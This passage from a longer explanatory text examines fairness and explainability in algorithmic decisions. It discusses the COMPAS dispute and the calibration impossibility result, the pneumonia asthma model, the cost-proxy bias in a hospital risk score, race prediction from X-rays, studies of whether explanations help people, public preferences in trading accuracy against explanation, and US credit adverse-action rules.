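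**Calibration by group** means that a given score or decision implies the same chance of repayment in both groups. Here, 93 percent of approved borrowers repay in each group (560 / 600 and 390 / 420). The shares are also close among people who were refused, of whom 35 percent in group A and 36 percent in group B would have repaid. A full check would compare the groups at every score, not just above and below the cut-off.

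The lender can therefore truthfully claim to hold both groups to the same standard of risk, even though it is more likely to refuse a reliable applicant from group B than one from group A. In practice, the lender's records make the equal standard easier to demonstrate than the difference in error rates, because the lender can't estimate that difference without approving a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse.

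### COMPAS and the conflict between measures

This disagreement became public in 2016, when ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

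Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores were calibrated, as Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) recount in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*. ProPublica's own counts give this some support, since 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended among those rated medium or high risk.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no score could have satisfied both sides. They considered three conditions:

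1. Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 30 percent, 30 percent reoffend.
2. Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The core of the argument takes a few lines. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, x the average score of its members who do not reoffend, and y the average score of those who do. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score must equal p:

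(1 − p)x + py = p

x = (1 − y) × p / (1 − p)

Conditions 2 and 3 require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the groups reoffend at different rates, p / (1 − p) is larger for the group that reoffends more often, so x can be the same in both only if y = 1. Then x = 0, and prediction is perfect. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

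For example, suppose that people who reoffend have an average score of 0.60 in both groups. If half of the first group reoffends, those in it who do not reoffend must have an average score of 0.40. If 40 percent of the second group reoffends, the average for those who do not must be 0.27. People who do not reoffend therefore get higher scores in the first group, even though nobody designed the model to treat the groups differently. In Broward County, about 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants reoffended, so some conflict like this was unavoidable.

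Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only when prediction is nearly perfect or the rates are nearly equal. The result applies to scores from any source, so the same conflict affects a three-rule list, a secret product and a judge's own estimates, and making a model explainable does not remove it.

The proof leaves open which condition to give up, and the choice depends partly on who is harmed by an error. A defendant detained because of a mistaken high score loses their liberty, which is a strong reason to compare error rates. A lender that sets interest rates from its estimates has more reason to insist on calibration, because borrowers in a group whose risk it overestimates will pay too much.

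All three conditions also rely on the recorded outcome being correct. Loftus and colleagues give the example of police who are more likely to unfairly decide that people from minorities have broken parole. A model could satisfy a fairness measure on those records and still preserve the bias in them.

### An error that doctors found by reading

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained models to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project still decided the network was too risky to use on patients.

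One of the other models was a set of readable rules, including one that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send people with asthma home would have withheld the care that had lowered their risk.

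The network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew ways to correct it for asthma, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could change the weight it gave to asthma.

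Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pair terms on records of 14,199 patients from the project. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Its 56 terms were too many to keep in mind at once, but doctors could inspect them one at a time. The model showed the asthma pattern again, along with two that the original project had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, possibly because these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a conference talk, Caruana says the old network had probably also learned about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time, because the readable rules did not include them.

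The curves also revealed problems in the data. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape because the dataset contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently considered rates in that range normal and entered zero instead, which they did for 91 percent of patients. The curve for age jumped at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect changes in insurance or habits after retirement, and the second might reflect doctors treating the very old differently.

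Testing by group would not have caught the asthma error. Patients with asthma in the test data had also received intensive care and died less often, so the model's low estimates for them were correct. The error lay in the intended use. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited model is right for an insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, but wrong for a doctor deciding who should get that care.

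Finding errors by reading a model depends on what the reader already knows. Doctors noticed the asthma curve because they knew that asthma is dangerous in a patient with pneumonia. They might have missed an equally misleading curve that matched their expectations.

### An error that researchers found by testing

US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

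The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year with about equal accuracy for Black and white patients, so it would have passed an audit that checked calibration against costs. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

The researchers then compared the scores with patients' illnesses. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. For the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts costs accurately will give Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. If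 equally ill Black and white patients had received the same scores, the Black share of the patients whom the hospital automatically identified would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Reading the model would probably not have revealed this. Its inputs included diagnoses, medications and past costs, which all look reasonable for predicting medical need. The fault was in the target, which a list of inputs and weights does not show. Someone who read in the documentation that the score predicted costs might have become suspicious, but only records of illness could show how large the problem was.

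Doctors who reviewed the patients corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

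Other deployers face the same risk. Police records measure arrests rather than crimes, and supervisors' ratings measure opinions of an employee's work. An employer whose screening tool predicts such ratings should also compare the tool's scores with something that depends less on a manager's view, such as completed training or sales. This may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method that identified the least biased target in a reanalysis of the cost problem, using a sample of 1,024 patients.

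### Race in medical images

With tabular data, a builder can at least see which columns might reveal a person's ethnicity, but an X-ray has no columns to check. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained ordinary deep networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists cannot reliably do.

| Image | AUC for identifying Black patients |
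|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, same source as the training images | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Chest X-ray, other sources | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT scan, same source | 0.96 |
| Chest CT scan, other hospitals | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.92 |
| Hand X-ray | 0.91 |
| Mammogram | 0.84 |

The researchers then tested several possible explanations. Body mass index predicted race barely better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.52 and 0.55. Breast density and age together reached only 0.61, and the diseases recorded for each patient reached 0.57 to 0.61. When they removed bone density information from chest X-rays, the networks still scored 0.94 to 0.96. No single part of the image accounted for the networks' ability to predict race, so cropping would not remove it.

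A network may also pick up information about race while learning another task. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to find disease on chest X-rays, froze every layer except the last, and replaced that layer with a new one trained to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86, so the frozen layers contained information about race even though they had not been trained to predict it.

This does not prove that the network used race when detecting disease. Banerjee and colleagues worry that if a model did use race to misdiagnose Black patients, a radiologist looking at the same images could not tell. They do not consider the ability to predict race a problem in itself. A saliency map would help little because the signal for race is spread over the whole image. A hospital therefore has to compare the network's missed diagnoses and false alarms across racial groups, which it can do only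 if it records patients' race and later confirms their diagnoses.

### Do people notice errors they could see?

Reading the pneumonia model revealed its errors because specialists went through it before anyone used it. Most users see a model's workings only while deciding a case, often in a hurry. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing the workings helps people in that position, using four experiments with 3,800 members of the public.

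In the first experiment, 1,250 participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York. Most had help from a linear model with either two or eight inputs. Some of these participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone who had a model saw the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour came from the presentation.

Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely than those who saw no weights. The last apartment was artificial, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Participants who could see this weight stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not.

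A second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail had distracted people from the strange combination of rooms.

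The participants were not property experts and had little at stake. The results still suggest two simple precautions for a lender or hospital, which are to have staff record their own judgment before they see the model's and to flag cases that are unlike the training data. The results are less informative about formal reviews, because an expert who studied the formula in advance could have asked why a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment should add as much value as the first.

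Professional training does not solve the problem either. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the model.

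| Help from AI | Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, but this did not lead clinicians to disregard the model. The heat maps reduced the harm by 2.3 points (95 percent interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues therefore could not rule out a substantial benefit, but even a 7.2-point reduction would leave more than a third of the harm.

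Explanations may be more useful to the engineers who check a model before release. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting false cues in training images. They added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of every child in one age group, so a network could recognise the group from the tag instead of the bones. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

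Saliency maps clearly highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and ran the network on images that contained it. On images without the tag, the maps gave no clear sign of a problem. An engineer who doesn't know about a cue has no reason to choose images that contain it. The maps also highlighted the tag in networks that did not rely on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

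In a separate experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for a flawed classifier was 4. With explanations but no warning about false cues, it was 3, so people were less confident in the model but did not reject it. The median was 2 only in the group that Adebayo and colleagues had warned about possible false cues and given a method that measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names. That method works well, but only for checking cues the user already suspects.

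Later work qualifies these findings. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that explanations often contain information about an unknown cue in forms that people do not notice. If so, software that compares thousands of explanations might find cues that a person looking at a few maps would miss. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, cites an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5 percent, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

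By contrast, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that when both the AI and a reader had misjudged a radiology report, seeing the explanation of the AI's wrong answer moved readers towards the right one. Heat maps may have done worse because they show only which parts of an image the network used, while readers of a text can check its explanation against words they understand.

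### Which faults show at which level

| Fault | Fully explainable | Partially explainable | Fully opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input works in a harmful direction, as asthma did | Visible to a reader who knows the subject | Often visible in a plot of average effects, unless combinations hide it | Found only if a tester suspects the input and varies it |
| An input stands in for ethnicity | The input and its weight are visible, but the link to ethnicity requires group data | The input may rank as important, and the link again requires group data | The signal may have no name or location |
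| The target is a poor proxy | Not visible in the model; requires documents and a second outcome | Same | Same |
| One group suffers more errors | Requires outcomes by group | Same | Same |
| The model relies on an accidental cue, such as a scanner or hospital | Visible if the cue is a named input | May appear in a ranking of inputs | May stay hidden until the model moves to a new site |

Explainability helps most with faults in how a model uses its inputs. By itself, it does not reveal a bad target, which was the fault in the hospital score, or unequal error rates, which were the complaint about COMPAS. A bank with a readable scorecard but no outcome data by group may therefore know less about how fair its model is than a hospital that has tested an opaque classifier on thousands of patients from each group. But the hospital would have no good way to find an error like the asthma rule.

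Checking for proxies requires both reading the model and analysing data. Suppose a scorecard deducts points for frequent changes of address, and the deduction falls three times as often on one ethnic group. Anyone can see the deduction by reading the scorecard, but finding the disparity requires group data, and judging whether the deduction improves predictions enough to justify keeping it requires repayment data.

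### Repairing a model

In an additive model, an expert can correct a single curve. Caruana and colleagues could set the asthma curve to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. They had adjusted every curve to average zero across the training patients, so removing one would not shift the model's predictions overall.

Deciding how high the new curve should be is harder. Setting it to zero gives patients with asthma the same risk as otherwise similar patients, but their risk without intensive care is probably higher. The data can't show how much higher, because few of these patients went without such care. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests another repair, adding an input that accounts for the misleading pattern and retraining the model. For example, if the new input recorded whether a patient was already under specialist care, the model could attribute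 the benefit to that care rather than to the asthma.

Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be less reliable. Wheezing and chronic lung disease often accompany asthma, so part of the same pattern could reappear in their curves.

Random forests and boosted trees have no single curve to edit, so staff who find a harmful input can retrain the model without it, or require that the predicted risk never fall as the input rises, and then repeat the group tests. Builders of an opaque image classifier can change the training data, for example by cropping out hospital tags or balancing the number of sick patients from each site. X-rays would still contain information about the patient's race after either change.

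Changing what a model predicts can reduce its bias at every level of explainability. Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer of the hospital score, which confirmed their findings on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same inputs and training method but replaced future cost with an index of cost and health. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent.

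The choice of target affected fairness much more than accuracy. In an experiment at the academic hospital, a model trained to predict costs and one trained to predict chronic conditions each selected the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores. The cost model's group accounted for 16.5 percent of all costs, and the chronic-condition model's group accounted for 12.1 percent. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the cost model's group and 26.7 percent of the other.

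### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender may have no obvious error to repair and still want to narrow the gap between groups. Since many different models can be about equally accurate, it can look among them for one that treats the groups more equally. US lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative. The lender would:

1. decide how much performance it is willing to lose, and which fairness measure it wants to improve;
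2. train many models with different inputs, settings and random starting points;
3. discard those that perform too poorly, and compare the rest on the fairness measure;
4. test the chosen model on new cases, in case its lead is due to luck.

Suppose the lender from the start of this section finds the following alternative:

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, group A / group B | 600 / 420 | 565 / 455 |
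| Repaid, group A / group B | 560 / 390 | 530 / 420 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Approval among good payers, group A / group B | 80% / 65% | 76% / 70% |
| Total approved / total repaid | 1,020 / 950 | 1,020 / 950 |

The lender makes the same number of loans and has the same number of defaults. The selection-rate ratio rises above 80 percent, and the error-rate difference shrinks from 15 points to about six. However, 30 fewer good payers from group A get a loan, while 30 more from group B do.

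The search is possible at any level, but a deployer can learn more from it when the models are explainable. Staff can see, for example, that the alternative gives less weight to changes of address and more to recent repayments, and judge whether that makes sense. With boosted trees or networks, they have only the test results. A deployer that buys an opaque model from a vendor usually can't retrain it, so it can only change the cut-off, ask the vendor to search, or compare rival products.

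### Can simplicity itself be unfair?

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that a preference for simple models can hurt disadvantaged groups because these models treat people alike despite differences that matter. In their mathematical framework, one group is disadvantaged because its members less often have the characteristics that predict success. They prove that for every simple model of this kind, there is a more complex one that is more accurate and fairer to that group.

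For example, an employer might have 200 places and 500 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 300 applicants have a degree, compared with 100 in group B. Graduates have a 70 percent chance of doing the job well. Among applicants without a degree, the fifth with strong experience have an 80 percent chance, and the rest have a 20 percent chance.

If the employer considers only degrees and picks graduates at random, it hires 150 people from group A and 50 from group B, and about 140 of them do well. If it also considers experience, it first hires the 120 experienced applicants without degrees, 80 of them from group B, and fills the other 80 places with graduates. In total, it now hires 100 people from each group, and about 152 do well. The degree-only rule missed the strongest applicants from group B because it grouped them with people who had poor prospects.

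Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that simplifying a model creates a reason to use group membership against people. Suppose that among applicants without degrees, 30 percent of those in group A have strong experience, but only 15 percent of those in group B do. An employer that ignores experience could then improve its predictions by taking group into account, since these applicants would have a 38 percent chance of success in group A and a 29 percent chance in group B. If the employer considered experience, group membership would not improve its predictions.

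The proof shows only that a better complex model exists. An employer may not find it, and any given opaque model may not be fairer. The proof also assumes that the outcome is the right one to predict, but the hospital score was complex, accurate and unfair because of its target. The improved model may still be readable, since the employer in the example needs only one more line on its scorecard. The objection is stronger when the missing facts are too many or too subtle to list, as they may be in free-text applications. Anyone who builds a short scorecard can also use the objection to test it, by checking whether some of the applicants it treats alike do much better than others and which group they come from.

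## What people prefer when they must trade accuracy against explanation

A deployer can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a model that people can follow, but that doesn't show whether the loss is worth accepting. Researchers have asked members of the public, job seekers and professionals that question. Their answers depend on the kind of decision, whose position they imagine themselves in, and how much accuracy the researchers said would be lost.

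### Two juries and four decisions

The citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry gave people the most time to think. The organisers advertised on a job website and a volunteering website and chose 36 of the 451 applicants, aiming to match England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and comfort with automated decisions. They excluded anyone with specialist knowledge and paid each juror £500 for the five days.

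On the first two days, one expert witness explained the trade-off between accuracy and explanation and another explained the law. A third argued for putting accuracy first and a fourth for putting explanation first. The jurors then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. According to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report*, the same three systems were on offer each time, with accuracies of 75, 85 and 95 percent. Van der Veer and colleagues report the votes:

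| Decision | Full explanation, 75% accurate | Partial explanation, 85% accurate | Almost no explanation, 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 (14%) | 31 (86%) |
| Kidney matching | 1 (3%) | 2 (6%) | 33 (92%) |
| Recruitment | 7 (19%) | 20 (56%) | 9 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 15 (42%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

The votes on recruitment and criminal justice were less clear than the two medical votes. In recruitment, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the partially explainable system, while the Manchester jurors split equally between all three systems. In criminal justice, the fully explainable system led by only two votes, and 21 jurors chose one of the two more accurate systems. If the jurors who chose the opaque system preferred partial to full explanation, the partially explainable system would have beaten the fully explainable one by 21 to 15 in a direct vote.

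### The jurors' reasons

In the stroke and kidney transplant cases, jurors thought mainly about saving lives and avoiding waste. A better match means fewer rejected kidneys, each of which could have helped someone else. Jurors also thought patients could do little with an explanation. One group remarked, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won."

In recruitment, jurors cared less about accuracy because they doubted that there was always one best person for a job. They wanted rejected applicants to learn what to improve. In criminal justice, they thought that explanations could guide an offender's rehabilitation and help officers discuss the decision with the offender. They also worried more about biased data in these two settings and expected explanations to help people find the bias. But some jurors thought an opaque system would be an improvement on biased officers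 and recruiters.

Support for accuracy in medicine came with reservations. Jurors asked who would be responsible for a fatal misdiagnosis, and feared that doctors would rely on the system too much and lose their own skills. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, interprets the juries' findings as ambivalence rather than a clear preference for accuracy.

Most jurors wanted an explanation from AI in settings where they would expect one from a person. Only one juror thought AI decisions needed explaining in settings where people don't normally explain theirs, and none wanted explanations in every setting.

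### Limits of the juries

Thirty-six jurors are too few to measure national opinion. Even in a random sample of that size, the 42 percent for full explanation in criminal justice would have a margin of error of about 16 points. The jurors also discussed each scenario before voting, so they may have influenced one another.

The witnesses also differed between settings. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association. In the other two scenarios, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to their decisions. A rejected applicant might have argued more strongly for explanations, or for accuracy.

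The accuracy figures were also hypothetical. The ICO acknowledges the objections that the trade-off was a false dichotomy and that jurors heard too little about how well accurate systems perform in new conditions. It also concedes that the questions may have led jurors to imagine themselves among the majority who get a correct decision. When it presented the results to industry, some participants doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis.

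### Choosing for an organisation

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025), 468 people took the role of deployer, whereas the jurors had considered what they wanted a hospital, employer or police force to use. Each person chose a system for one of four tasks: predicting an eye disease, screening job applicants, predicting loan repayment or selecting offenders for rehabilitation. The systems had the same accuracy levels as in the juries, again with full, partial or no transparency.

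The odds of preferring accuracy were about 1.9 times as high in medicine as in hiring or credit, and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. Among participants who saw error rates and did not have to justify their choice, the fitted model implies that about 41 percent would choose the opaque system in medicine and 27 percent in hiring. The juries also supported the opaque system more in medicine than in hiring, but their support for it in medicine was far stronger.

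The statistical model explained only about 4 percent of the variation in choices, so the task people faced did little to predict what they would choose. People who generally trusted automated systems leaned towards accuracy, and those who enjoyed exploring technology leaned towards transparency. However, participants answered questions about these traits after choosing a system, so the choice may have affected their answers.

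Half the participants saw the systems' performance stated as accuracy (such as 95 percent correct) and half saw it stated as error (5 percent wrong). The wording made no detectable difference to which system they chose, but those who saw accuracy figures rated their chosen system as slightly more competent and trusted it slightly more. A vendor could therefore gain some trust by reporting accuracy instead of error.

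Participants in that study spent about seven minutes on it and were not professional buyers. In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) tested 40 cost experts at a German car maker on a task much like their own work, predicting how a design change would affect a car's cost. The experts could use a method that looks up similar past cases (average error of 13.8 on the company's data), a linear regression (11.0) or a boosted-tree model (8.8).

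Each expert made 16 choices under different conditions. They picked the boosted trees, the most accurate and least explainable option, 26 percent of the time. Explanation mattered more to them early in a project and when estimated costs were far above target. Hammann and Wouters argue that experts then need to question an estimate, combine it with their own knowledge and defend it to colleagues. A loan officer who has to justify a refusal may have similar needs. But the experts were pricing cars, so their choices don't show how people would weigh an error that harms an applicant or patient.

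### Wanting an explanation and giving one up

People can value explanations highly and still give them up for accuracy. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues showed this in seven studies with 2,475 participants in total (*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). They called an AI system explainable if people could understand its decisions in non-technical terms.

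In the first study, 170 people rated how important explanations were for 20 uses of AI, assuming that each system was accurate. Parole reviews got the highest median rating, 5 out of 5, and organising pictures got the lowest, 2. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that decided by itself and AI that only advised a person. Samples representative of the US and UK gave similar results, with average ratings of about 3.7. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high and when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines.

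Another study varied accuracy from 60 to 90 percent without making people choose between accuracy and explanation. People rated explanations as slightly less important as accuracy rose, but the average importance rating stayed above 3.7 even at 90 percent.

In the last two studies, participants had to trade accuracy against explainability by moving a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they favoured accuracy, and more so when stakes were high or resources scarce. These same conditions had made explanations seem more important when participants did not have to give up accuracy to get them. In the larger study, with 1,344 people, stakes had a real but tiny effect of 0.06 standard deviations.

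The slider made accuracy hard to give up, because a system that is not at all accurate is useless however well anyone can explain it. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy mentioned "mistakes", which may have led people to favour it.

Jurors gave explanation more weight in prosecution than in kidney matching, though both are serious matters, so high stakes alone don't explain their votes. The ICO suggests other differences between the settings, including how urgent the decision is, whether people can change the facts behind it and how much room there is for bias.

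Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey by Diprose and colleagues in which 88 percent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI to AI without explanations. Like Nussberger and colleagues' early studies, and unlike the jury votes, the survey didn't ask people to give up any accuracy, so its result doesn't contradict those votes. A physician could prefer explainable AI in the survey and still choose the more accurate system for stroke diagnosis.

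Doctors may also have more use for explanations than patients do. They answer for their decisions and have to discuss them with patients, who already rely on someone else's expertise. *AI-Support-Systems in Health Care Decisions*, which Krügel, Uhl and Bodenschatz presented in 2026, found that people who imagined being the patient favoured accuracy more strongly than those who imagined being the physician or a neutral observer.

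### Job seekers and the value of procedure

A preference for accuracy in a forced choice doesn't show how much people value accuracy and explanation when they could have both. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, varied the two independently. They showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. They randomized each system's error rate and five other features.

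| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that a job seeker chooses it |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 points |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 points |
| Rejected applicants can have a human review | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
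| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

People valued an explanation less than half as much as the large cut in wrongful rejections, but nearly twice as much as a bias audit. Wang and colleagues warn against treating these figures as exchange rates. The study also presented every feature as free and did not specify its quality, so an applicant who imagined detailed feedback might value a vague letter much less.

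Explanations and appeals did not matter more to people when systems made more mistakes, although they should have if people valued them mainly as ways to catch mistakes. People may value being treated with respect whatever the error rate, or they may doubt that an appeal would work in a system that is often wrong. In either case, an employer that makes its tool more accurate but removes the right to a review can't assume that applicants will consider themselves better off.

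The public may also use the word "accuracy" more broadly than researchers do. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026), a study of 777 people, found that participants regarded unfair or manipulated results as failures of accuracy. Someone who votes for the most accurate system may therefore also expect it to be fair, which a high share of correct answers doesn't guarantee.

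### When people avoid or misuse explanations

People can say they want explanations and still avoid them. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to overrule it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations covered only financial factors or the borrowers' demographics were hidden. If a bank's staff rarely open the explanations, they may be avoiding what they would learn from them.

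*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports an experiment with 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, in which AI that explained its reasoning could lead to worse decisions than AI that gave only a recommendation. People's demand for explanations is therefore not evidence that explanations improve their decisions.

### What preferences can settle

In the juries and in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, giving up all explanation cut errors from 25 to 5 in every 100 decisions. Measured accuracy gaps between opaque and explainable models on tabular credit data are usually far smaller. Someone who would give up an explanation to prevent 20 mistakes in 100 might not give it up to prevent one. So a lender can't cite these studies as public support for an opaque credit model without showing that the model is much more accurate than an explainable one.

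People state these preferences before they know whether the system will be wrong about them. At 95 percent accuracy, 500 of 10,000 applicants receive a wrong decision, and they most need reasons they can challenge. Most people's willingness to accept an opaque system is a weak justification for denying those 500 an explanation.

The studies are more useful for showing why people want explanations. Jurors wanted rejected job applicants to learn how to improve, and a list of influential inputs may not tell applicants that. The votes also support van der Veer and colleagues' view that citizens may not want a rule requiring explanations for every AI decision.

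A deployer could repeat the exercise with its own figures. For example, a lender whose opaque model is right in 86 of 100 cases and whose explainable model is right in 85 could show customers both figures, along with the refusal letter it could send using each model. It should ask some of them to imagine that they have been wrongly refused, because the juries mostly did not explore that position.

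## What the law asks for in credit, hiring, medicine and public decisions

A lender may not be free to give up explanations for a more accurate model, even if most customers would accept that, because the law often sets minimum requirements. The main laws require reasons for the person affected, evidence from tests, human review, or some mix of the three, rather than sorting models into levels of explainability.

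### Reasons for a refused loan in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bars lenders from discriminating. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, puts the act into practice through Regulation B, which also requires lenders to tell refused applicants why. Within 30 days of receiving a complete application, a lender must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them, as a sample letter in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* does.

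The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives to describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal factor, even one that applicants would find puzzling, such as the age of the car that a loan would pay for. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender also can't simply reply that the applicant's score was too low. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation, which calls such statements "insufficient".

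The law requires little detail. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. An applicant therefore learns which facts counted but not how they combined, and a partially explainable model can provide that level of detail.

The sample forms include a checklist of common reasons, but a lender may not tick the closest one if it isn't the true reason. A lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". By the same logic, a lender whose model penalises people for where they shop must mention shopping in the reason it gives, not just "poor credit performance".

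The CFPB (2022) stated that lenders owe specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms, and the CFPB (2023) addressed lenders that use AI and choose ill-fitting reasons from a checklist. The agency withdrew both documents, along with dozens of others, on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as saying that the withdrawals are "not necessarily final".

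The agency withdrew its explanation of how the regulation applies to complex models, but the regulation and its commentary still require accurate reasons, with no exception for models that are hard to understand. A lender would therefore be unwise to treat the withdrawal as permission to stop explaining its decisions.

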